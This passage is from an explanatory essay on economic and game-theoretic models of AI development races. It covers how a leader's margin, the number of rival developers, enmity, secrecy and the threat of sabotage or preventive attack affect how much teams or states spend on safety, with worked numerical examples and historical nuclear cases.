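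Suppose the leader has a capability of 3 and the second team has 2.6, a gap of 0.4. If enmity is 1, the second team has nothing to lose and drops all its precautions, which gives it a score of 2.6. The leader can then keep a safety of only 0.4 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the second team keeps a safety of 0.4, the leader can keep 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. With a gap of 1 or more, the leader takes every precaution at any level of enmity.

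The leader always wins in this version, so only the leader can cause the disaster. The second team never gets to switch on its system, but what it is prepared to do limits how careful the leader can be.

### How the number of teams enters

The formula for the leader's safety doesn't contain the number of teams. To study the effect of adding teams, Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each team's capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point. That point seldom decides the race when μ is large, because the teams differ so much in capability, but when μ is small, a team can easily win by being reckless.

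When n teams are scattered at random over this range, the average gap between the best and the second best is μ/(n + 1), so every added team narrows it. Averaging the danger over all possible gaps gives, for μ of at least e,

danger = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n)

The table shows the results for μ = 4 and e = 1.

| Teams | Average gap | Chance that the gap is below 1 | Average danger |
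|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 44% | 23% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 58% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 76% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 94% | 65% |

With two teams, the average gap is more than enough for complete safety. The average danger is still 23 per cent, because in 44 per cent of races the gap is smaller than complete safety requires.

In this version, the number of teams matters only because more teams narrow the gap. If the gap is 0.5 and enmity is 1, the danger is 50 per cent whether there are two teams or two hundred. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, but the effect of a merger depends on which teams merge. Merging the best two teams widens the gap to the next rival, but merging the fourth and fifth usually leaves the danger unchanged. If the merged team becomes strong enough to threaten the leader, the race becomes more dangerous.

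Reducing enmity can lower the danger as much as removing teams. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the danger with five teams falls from 45 to 27 per cent, between the figures for two and three teams at full enmity. Bova and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce enmity by promising to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner has pledged half the prize to causes that all the teams value as highly as winning, losing is only half as bad, and enmity is effectively halved.

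The model flatly contradicts the argument for a thousand equals. With a thousand independent teams, the average gap is 0.004 and the danger is 99.6 per cent. But that argument assumes the other 999 can respond when one of them does harm, and in the model they can't, because the first failure ruins everybody. The model gives a good reason to prefer a wide gap when nobody could contain an accident. However, it leaves out the risk that the winner would then dominate the rest, so it counts a leader with an overwhelming advantage as perfectly safe.

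In other models, the number of developers also matters in ways that don't depend on the gap. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work in which the number of developers shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less, including a variant in which no team knows any team's capability, even its own. This is plausible because a laboratory may know exactly how many researchers and computers it has without knowing how hard the problem is.

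A team in this position can only weigh averages. If it cuts its safety by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it has thrown away x of safety. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

s = min(1, μ/(en))

Here the number of teams matters directly. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it has little to lose by being careless.

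In another variant, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability x then chooses a safety of x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is smaller, where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity. Strong teams are more careful because they expect to win, while weak teams take more risk for a chance of winning. With full enmity (e = 1), a team with a capability of 3 chooses the maximum safety of 1 against one rival but only 0.6 against four.

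The formulas give these average dangers for e = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 8% | 33% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

In every column, the danger is greatest when teams know everyone's capability. When teams know only their own, the weak ones take the risks, but a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too, which seldom happens when capabilities vary widely. When capabilities are public, any close contest at the top is dangerous, even between two very strong teams that would both have been careful if they had not known each other's capability.

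The same reasoning explains why five teams are safer than two in the middle row when μ is 10. With more teams, the best one is less likely to be weak. This is the only case in the model where adding developers reduces the danger, and it requires both secrecy and a technology in which skill matters much more than recklessness.

Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill counts for little. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the danger is 67 per cent if everyone's capability is public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own. In that situation, a team that learns it is well behind can let the other win without much regret.

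Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that the finding about public knowledge also depends on how reliably the highest score wins, which they call decisiveness. In their model, research involves luck, so a state with a lower score can still come first. At zero decisiveness the winner is random, and at very high values the smallest advantage settles the race, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed. In an example with high enmity, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness passes 6, the level at which an advantage of a tenth of a point in the final score gives a state a 65 per cent chance of winning. Below that level, luck matters more, so states that see they are close gain little by cutting corners, and public knowledge is safer.

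They illustrate the point with two contests from the Cold War:

- In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and showed publicly that it was slightly ahead. The United States, which had not been in much of a hurry, rushed its own satellite programme, failed with a launch in December and succeeded in January.
- In the same month the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's production of long-range missiles. The United States could not see the real number, believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

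Emery-Xu and colleagues treat Sputnik as a close race with public information and the missiles as a wide gap with private information. The cases fit the theory but do little to test it. Sputnik was launched on a modified long-range missile, so the Americans were reacting to both pieces of news at once. And the number of missiles a country builds measures its haste, not how careful it is.

### Leaders that can stop

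A team in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses its safety once and then races to the end. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause to make the technology as safe as possible. A catastrophe in their model can be far worse than losing the race. When the states are nearly equal, both race unless they fear a catastrophe very much. When the gap is larger, the leader can be confident of winning despite the delay, so it may pause while the other state races for a small chance of overtaking.

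*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper by economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that decide at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises steadily at some fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, both firms face a hazard that may grow with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

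The two economists compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which they call pacing, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then stops until either safety or its rival catches up. If the two firms are level at the threshold, they advance together only as fast as safety does. The leader may choose to go past the threshold because a small excess carries little risk if the hazard grows gradually.

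Whether pacing can last depends on the hazard. An example with invented figures shows how the two cut-off points arise. In this example, a firm's own progress at full speed adds 40 percentage points a year to its profit growth, its rival's progress at full speed subtracts 30, and safety advances at half of full speed. The firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year, and the hazard is constant whenever the frontier is above the threshold.

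Each firm's profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race and by 5 per cent if both move at a safe speed, so slowing down together lowers each firm's growth by 5 points. A firm that slows down alone while its rival races gives up 20 points, half of the 40 that come from its own progress.

| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
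| Between 5% and 20% a year | Either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing, but not racing by both at all times |

The middle range includes both end points. In general, the lower cut-off is (1 − g) times the growth the firms gain when both advance, and the upper cut-off is (1 − g) times the growth a firm gains from its own progress alone. If safety advanced at 90 per cent of full speed, the cut-offs would fall to 1 and 4 per cent, because a firm would lose little by waiting for safety. Faster safety research therefore reduces the danger directly and also makes restraint more likely.

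The cut-offs are alarmingly high for a disaster that might kill people outside the two firms. Even with a 15 per cent annual chance of catastrophe, it could be in each firm's own interest to race. This is a hazard externality, since the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account.

### When a longer lead makes the leader less careful

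In this model, a larger lead doesn't always make the leader more careful. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gradually loses its extra profits until the two are level. The rival doesn't slow down until then, so a leader with a longer lead has to wait longer for the rival to slow down.

With the same invented figures and a hazard of 10 per cent, two level firms at the threshold would each be about 50 per cent richer if they paced than if they raced. A leader at the threshold would also slow down if its lead was less than about 1.6 years of full-speed work. With a longer lead, it would race for ever. If the hazard were above 20 per cent, the leader would slow down however far ahead it was.

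This is almost the reverse of the earlier result, in which a wider gap always meant more care. The results differ because a lead is worth different things in the two models. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, there is a single prize and a team gains nothing by winning it by a wider margin, so a team that is well ahead might as well give up some of its lead for safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn money continuously, and earn more the further ahead they are, so every month spent on safety costs them earnings. A company that sells its best systems while developing better ones seems closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, while a secret state project aimed at one decisive weapon seems closer to that of Armstrong and colleagues.

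### Capabilities hidden until deployment

AI companies often use a new system internally before they release it, so their rivals learn of their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh added this lag to their model. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret until it releases its new system. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that the rival can't erase.

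In the middle range of hazards, pacing is therefore possible only if the lag is short enough. With the invented figures and a hazard of 10 per cent, the lag can be up to about three years and four months. At 6 per cent, where the firms have less to gain from restraint, it can be no more than eight months. Outside the middle range the lag makes no difference, because pacing is always impossible below the lower cut-off and always possible above the upper one. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal systems.

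Secrecy is dangerous in this model, although it reduced the danger in the earlier one. Teams in the earlier model made one final choice, so knowing about a rival could only lead them to take less care when they saw that the race was close. Firms that can change speed at any time can use the same knowledge to check that their rival is keeping to their bargain.

Even then, more transparency doesn't always help. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that cannot start again once they have stopped. If news about a rival travels very slowly, both firms may race until disaster, because neither can expect the other to respond in time if it stops. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster news can make things worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped instead of stopping unconditionally. Early stopping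 becomes stable again only when news travels fast enough.

### When a lead does not buy safety

All these models apply only if the leader wants to avoid the disaster and estimates its probability correctly. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model uses its spare capability for precautions because it expects to lose everything if its system fails. A leader that wrongly believed its system was already safe would take no precautions, so the danger would be the same whether its nearest rival was a day or a decade behind. Alexander feared that people like Dr. Amoral already controlled the leading AI teams, in which case the models would not apply.

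To use its lead for caution, a developer also has to know how far ahead it is, and the Manhattan Project did not. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Emery-Xu and colleagues relate that he privately urged the government to allow more time for calculations and tests. The calculations showed that ignition was improbable, but some scientists remained uneasy until the first test. The government had hurried partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the American one if he had known that. The United States had time to be more careful. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so fear of a German bomb explains the haste of the earlier years better than the decision to go ahead in July 1945.

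The finding that the number of teams matters only through the gap also depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests contribute to the risk, the states took fewer precautions, because each bears the full loss of speed from its own caution but gets only part of the resulting safety. If the loser contributes as much to safety as the winner, enmity is complete and neither state knows its capability, each chooses half as much safety as before, unless it had more safety than it needed. Followers may also behave less predictably than the models assume. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a moderately hostile follower holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up. In a laboratory race described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race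 Experiment* (2026), by contrast, falling behind made players less careful.

The most serious objection is that a lead doesn't help if nobody knows how to make the technology safe. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this case in reply to people who want the "good guys" to win the race to superintelligence. It argues that present methods do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend, and that solving such a problem would normally take much trial and error, but superintelligence leaves no room for error. Physicists understood the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, and its operators had a safety manual that they neglected. AI developers have neither that understanding nor a manual, so on this view it doesn't matter who wins or how careful they mean to be.

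We can put the objection into the model of Armstrong and colleagues by limiting the safety that anyone can achieve. Suppose the chance of disaster is at least 90 per cent whatever the leader does, so that s can't rise above 0.1. With full enmity, a gap of 0.1 is then enough for the leader to take every known precaution, and a larger lead doesn't reduce the danger further. Neither the gap nor the number of developers now makes much difference. In the example with μ = 4, the average danger is 90.2 per cent with two teams and 90.6 per cent with five, compared with 23 and 45 per cent without the limit.

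Greenblatt's plans for a company with a few months' lead make sense only if concentrated work can reduce the danger by a useful amount in that time. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is almost no chance of that. Nobody can settle this by measurement, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence and seen how often the precautions work.

In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the disagreement is about g, the speed at which safety advances. They assume that g is constant, above zero and unaffected by what the firms do. If researchers learn about safety mainly by studying more capable systems, the threshold would move more slowly once the leader stopped. If they have no idea how to proceed, it would hardly move at all. A leader that stopped at the threshold would then be waiting for safety advances that might never come, and its lead would determine only how long it could wait before a second developer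 faced the same choice.

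## What developers and states do when they fall behind

A developer that falls behind can take more technical risk to catch up, for example by skipping tests, or it can give up and let the leader finish. A state can also attack or sabotage the leader. A large lead is much safer if it persuades followers to give up than if it makes them desperate, so the case for or against one depends partly on which response is more likely.

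### When a gamble makes sense

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models this decision for two states. Each state's knowledge of the technology grows by chance. In every period, a state can wait or deploy, and if it deploys, it can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. Deploying may win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or have no effect, in which case the race continues. A state that has fully mastered the technology can win without risk. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, enmity (e) measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster.

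The laggard's choice is easiest to see if we assume that the leader is sure to win safely as long as the laggard waits. Let d be the chance that the laggard's attempt causes a disaster and w the chance that it wins. Waiting costs the laggard e. Deploying costs it d on average from disasters, plus e in the cases where the attempt has no effect and the leader wins after all. Deploying is therefore better if d + e(1 − d − w) is less than e, which simplifies to

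d ÷ (d + w) < e

The left side is the chance of a disaster, given that the attempt has any effect. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 40 per cent chance of winning, the left side is 0.2, and the laggard gambles if losing is more than a fifth as bad as a disaster. A weaker laggard with the same 10 per cent risk but only a 5 per cent chance of winning gambles only if losing is more than two-thirds as bad as a disaster.

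The full model produces the same pattern. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so a gap is safer than a close race. But if the states are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, the laggard cuts corners, and the danger to both states falls once it has caught up. Stafford and his co-authors compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to risk disqualification by cheating, those far behind accept defeat, and those a moderate distance behind can win only by cutting a corner.

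Among bitter enemies, a moderate gap can be the most dangerous. The laggard can gamble on switching on its system before the leader has finished, and the leader may respond by taking more risk itself, partly to win before the laggard can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the danger falls steadily as the gap widens, because only the winner ever switches on its system.

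Making the technology safer can also tempt a laggard back into the race. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard can be content to wait if its best version has more than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but it always deploys if the chance is lower. The simplified rule puts this threshold at 15 per cent, because half of the laggard's attempts have no effect. Cutting the chance of disaster from 18 to 16 per cent could therefore increase the overall danger. The model may understate the danger in general, because its results describe the safest outcome when several are possible.

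### An experiment with paired players

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race. They described the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired volunteers online, and each volunteer played a company that chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. The rules were as follows:

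- A Safe choice moves the player forward 1 step, and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps.
- Two Safe players earn 1 unit each for the round, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. It then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average.
- The player with more steps at the end wins 100 units. Players who tie get 50 each.
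- The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Players who tie face the same risk, but a loser faces none.

Players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk. Before collecting data, the two researchers registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. People chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict their Unsafe choices.

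The researchers added the group with a maximum of 10 per cent after seeing how people in the other two behaved. This group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a statistically significant difference. But 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group, so the groups differed in nationality as well as risk.

The rules help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins and earns 110.4, with a risk of setback equal to one-ninth of the maximum. Even with a maximum of 90 per cent, that risk is only 10 per cent, so the player can expect about 99 units. Whatever the maximum risk, a player facing a careful rival can expect to earn more by being slightly less careful.

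Researchers had expected a sharper response because of an earlier model. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studied developers who copy whichever behaviour earns more, in a race for a prize much larger than the income from any single round. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, everyone gains from it as long as the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent, because prizes arrive 1.5 times as often and at least two-thirds of them survive. When the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe development still spreads, although everyone would be better off with safe development.

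The higher threshold comes from comparing careful and reckless developers when half of their rivals are careful. A careful developer gets half a prize against a careful rival and nothing against a reckless one, which averages a quarter of a prize. A reckless developer gets a whole prize against a careful rival and half against a reckless one, which averages three-quarters, and it wins 1.5 times as often. Its average is therefore 1.125 prizes before setbacks, so caution earns more only if fewer than two in nine reckless winners keep their prize, meaning a risk of loss above about 78 per cent. The groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent fall on opposite sides of this threshold, yet people in both behaved alike. The comparison is only rough because the experiment's prize was smaller relative to the earnings from each round.

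After the two predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. They ran regressions on 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward. Positive numbers in the table mean that Unsafe choices were more likely.

| What came before the decision | Full model without the player's first move | Full model with the player's first move |
|---|---|---|
| The rival had just chosen Unsafe | +0.640 (p = 0.001) | +0.607 (p = 0.002) |
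| Each step ahead of the rival, when both had just chosen Safe | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |

Each step ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296). An Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds by 80 to 90 per cent, so people seem to have reacted more to the rival's last move than to their own position.

The result about position is fragile. It is barely significant in one full model and not significant in the other, and it applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the coefficients add up to +0.170, so being further ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. The coefficient is also slightly positive in simpler regressions that assume position has the same effect in every situation. One likely reason is that Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so players who often choose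 Unsafe tend to be in the lead.

The stronger result has a similar weakness. When the researchers allowed each pair to have its own general level of recklessness, the coefficient for the rival's last move fell to 0.282 and was no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction may therefore come from differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting the coefficients as causal, but the title of their paper overstates the evidence.

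The stakes were also very different from those of a real race. Participants received £2 for taking part and a bonus of at most £5, and the prize for winning was worth £2. A setback cost the winner money and hurt nobody else. In a race for a dangerous technology, the loser and many bystanders could die. That risk might make people more careful, but it might also make caution seem pointless, because a careful developer could still die from its rival's mistake. The players also could not quit, bargain or attack each other. Someone who was behind and chose Safe may have been cautious or stopped trying, and we can't tell which from the data.

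### Giving up

Economists studied why competitors drop out of races long before anyone modelled a race to build AI. Christopher Harris and John Vickers analysed firms competing for a patent that only the winner could have in the 1980s, as did Drew Fudenberg and three colleagues in 1983, about four decades before Fudenberg's work with Koh on AI. In the simplest version of these races, a follower that is only slightly behind drops out at once.

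Suppose the patent is worth 100. The leader has three stages of research left and the follower has four. Each stage costs 10 at ordinary speed and more in a hurry. The patent is worth more than the extra cost of hurrying, so if the follower speeds up, the leader will speed up just as much and still finish first. The follower would spend money and still lose, so it quits. The leader can then slow down to the cheapest pace.

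This argument fails if the follower can overtake before the leader has time to respond. A lucky discovery or progress that the leader cannot see might allow that. The follower then has some chance of winning, so a small gap no longer guarantees that it will drop out. Large gaps discourage followers even in models with luck, according to work that *Safety Not Guaranteed* surveys.

Followers in a dangerous race have other reasons to continue. A firm in a patent race must spend more money to go faster, while the developer of a dangerous technology can also go faster by exposing other people to danger. The stakes can also be higher, because a state that loses a race for a military technology may fear for its independence, while a firm that loses a patent race loses some profits. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing arrangement, the follower never gives up and races until it draws level.

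Emery-Xu and colleagues see the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as an example of discouragement. Most countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers, so they accept help with civilian nuclear technology instead of starting a race they would lose. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build a bomb but chose not to take the risk. North Korea, which was much more hostile towards its rivals, built one.

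These cases fit the theory, but another explanation is that many countries had allies to protect them or no enemy that justified the expense. The size of the gap can't have been decisive for North Korea, which could never have matched the American arsenal and needed only enough weapons to deter an attack. When even the ninth country to build a weapon gains something from it, a large lead discourages followers less than it would if only the first country gained.

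A leader can also offer a follower something if it gives up. In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. No outside authority has to enforce the pact, because each side would lose by breaking it. When being ahead is very valuable, however, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither very small nor very large. That seems plausible, because a follower that is almost level would want a lot in exchange for its good chance of winning, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries.

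### Mistaken beliefs about who is ahead

Leaders and followers react to the gap they think exists, which may be quite different from the real one, so a state that wants its rival to give up has a reason to exaggerate its progress. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Khrushchev boasted about missile production because Soviet leaders hoped the United States would think itself far behind, stay out of an arms race and give way in foreign policy.

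The Soviet bluff about missiles had the opposite effect and made the United States try harder. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the American build-up continued even after the bluff was exposed, reaching more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The United States had the larger economy and good reason to think it could catch up, whereas a poorer country that believed it was behind might have given up.

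A leader that underestimates its lead can also be dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a lead of 0.8 and full enmity can maintain a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If it wrongly believes that its rival is only 0.2 behind, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent even though its real lead has not changed.

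Secrecy can also prevent a race if rivals don't know there is anything to catch up with. South Africa put secrecy above speed in its nuclear weapons programme, assembling its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that this did not lead its rivals to build bombs, and that other governments responded only moderately because they did not know how far South Africa had got. They classify the case as a small gap with a capable leader, which is odd because South Africa was decades behind both superpowers. The case is evidence that rivals react less to hidden progress, but it is weaker evidence that secrecy makes a close race safer.

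### Why a growing lead can provoke an attack

A state that cannot catch up may attack the leader to stop it. Attacking can make sense even if both states would prefer peace, because the leader cannot credibly promise how it will behave once it is stronger. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 work on war for the general point that a state may attack to prevent a rival's technology from shifting the balance of power.

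In an example with invented numbers, two states dispute territory and influence worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Today the follower would win half the time, so its expected gain from a war is 40 (half of 100, minus 10). In a year, the leader's new technology will have cut the follower's chance of winning to one in ten, which reduces the follower's expected gain to zero.

A peaceful division that gave the follower 45 and the leader 55 would be better for both than a war today. But in a year, the leader could demand almost everything, and the follower would have to accept. The leader can promise now not to do this, and may mean it, but nothing will force it or its next government to keep the promise. The follower therefore attacks, because the 40 it could get from war today is more than the little it can expect later.

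The follower in this example attacks because it expects the balance to change. If its chance of winning were one in ten both now and in a year, it would gain nothing by attacking now. A steady lead is therefore less provocative than a growing one, even if the steady lead is larger. In AI, the lead could begin to grow quickly once AI systems do most of the research, so a follower would be most tempted to attack just before then.

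The attacker also has to judge how much time it has. In a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, which Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, a strong state has only unreliable information about a weaker state's progress in developing new weapons. The estimated time until the weapons are ready predicts preventive war better than the existence of the programme does. If the same holds for AI, the period just before an expected breakthrough would be the most dangerous, and a false report that a breakthrough was near could be enough to start a war.

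Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack the leader in AI. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres might, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over apparently harmless research.

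Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for concern. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where tension between China and the United States is already high. They also quote President Trump as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that policymakers may not dismiss the technology for long.

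The nuclear record offers little direct evidence on whether states that fall behind will attack the leader. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq did not yet have the bomb and so could not retaliate with one. No country has attacked an established nuclear power to stop it from extending its lead. While only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union could not strike the American bomb factories and relied on espionage instead.

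### Deterrence by sabotage

The leader's inability to make a believable promise would matter less if followers could always stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, builds on this idea. It proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age. Under it, each state expects its rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, so none makes one. The sabotage might begin with hacking the computers that train the system and go as far as bombing data centres.

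Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this situation already existed, because data centres are large, expensive and hard to protect. To keep it stable, they recommended that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and find ways to check on one another's projects.

Other specialists soon questioned whether the threat would work, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, described how the proposal would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues cite both and add that the balance of power would be hard to judge, because AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Rivals may therefore disagree about whether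 anyone has crossed the line.

To deter a state, sabotage also has to be far more reliable than nuclear retaliation. If dominance is worth ten times as much to the state as the project it would lose to sabotage, it will go ahead unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. By contrast, even a 40 per cent chance that one missile submarine would survive an attack is a powerful deterrent. If sabotage fails, the leader is free to win and may then be able to block any further attack.

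Rivals are more likely to deter a leader if they threaten more damage, but such threats are also more dangerous to carry out. If rivals could inflict a loss as great as the value of dominance, a 50 per cent chance of success would be enough to deter the leader. Inflicting that loss would mean attacking much more than one project, and the victim might respond with nuclear weapons.

Even successful sabotage may only delay a rival's work. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain destroyed the heavy-water equipment at Vemork, a plant in occupied Norway that supplied the German nuclear programme. The plant was producing again within months, and American aircraft bombed it that November. The Allies had overestimated the German programme, but they were already at war, so acting on this mistake did much less harm than attacking a rival in peacetime would.

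An attack on a data centre would destroy computers, but the developer's staff would keep their knowledge, and copies of its models might survive elsewhere. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of a rival state, whose sabotage sets it back by five. If capability doubles every four months, the leader goes from being 2.8 times as capable as its rival to 1.2 times. It is further from dominating anyone, but the race is now close and hostile, which gives both sides more reason to cut corners. If the sabotage sets the leader back by more than six months, the attacker takes the lead and becomes the next target.

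The risk of mistaken sabotage also rises with the number of rival states, because any one of them can act alone. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. If each of five rivals independently had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the leader was about to break out, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41 per cent.

A follower that is years behind in AI may still be able to bomb a data centre, so the threat of sabotage can restrain the leader. If the leader's systems become good enough to keep out hackers and shoot down missiles, that threat will no longer work. A follower that expects this has a reason to attack before it happens.

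## How the number of developers changes spending on speed and safety

Developers may cut corners even when nobody is ahead. Suppose a third laboratory joins two competitors, and all three are equally capable. None of them has a lead that gives it time to spare or needs to gamble to catch up. Each must still decide how much to spend on speed and how much on safety, and the newcomer may change that decision. Armstrong and colleagues found that when teams know each other's capabilities, an extra team matters only if it narrows the gap between the top two. In two economic models from 2026, all firms start level, so there is no gap to narrow.

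The two models add firms in different ways. In one, more firms share the same total resources, as when a regulator breaks up a large company. In the other, each new firm brings its own computers, as when a new company enters the field.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first. Spending on safety delays its AGI but makes it less likely to cause "doom". When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom.

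A much simpler model with invented figures shows how this can happen. It is not the model in their paper, but it leads to the same main results. Its rules are as follows:

- The share of its budget that a firm spends on speed is also the chance that its AGI causes a disaster. A firm that spends 20 per cent on speed runs a 20 per cent risk.
- If the whole industry spent everything on speed, AGI would take one year on average. If it spent 20 per cent, AGI would take five.
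- The first firm to reach AGI gains 1 if its system is safe, and the others gain nothing. A disaster costs every firm 1, whoever caused it.
- Firms discount the future at 5 per cent a year, and each chooses the split that is best for itself.

| Firms | Share spent on speed (and chance of disaster) | Average time to AGI | Average result for each firm when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 8.6 years | +0.77 |
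| 2 | 21% | 4.7 years | +0.18 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 years | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 3.7 years | −0.08 |
| 5 | 28% | 3.6 years | −0.13 |

A single firm hurries only to get the prize sooner, while a firm with rivals also hurries to get it before they do. With two firms, a firm that spends more on speed would have won half of the resulting victories anyway. With five, it would have won only a fifth of them, so it gains more from the extra speed. Adding the first rival makes by far the largest difference in this example, and adding the fifth makes hardly any.

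### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

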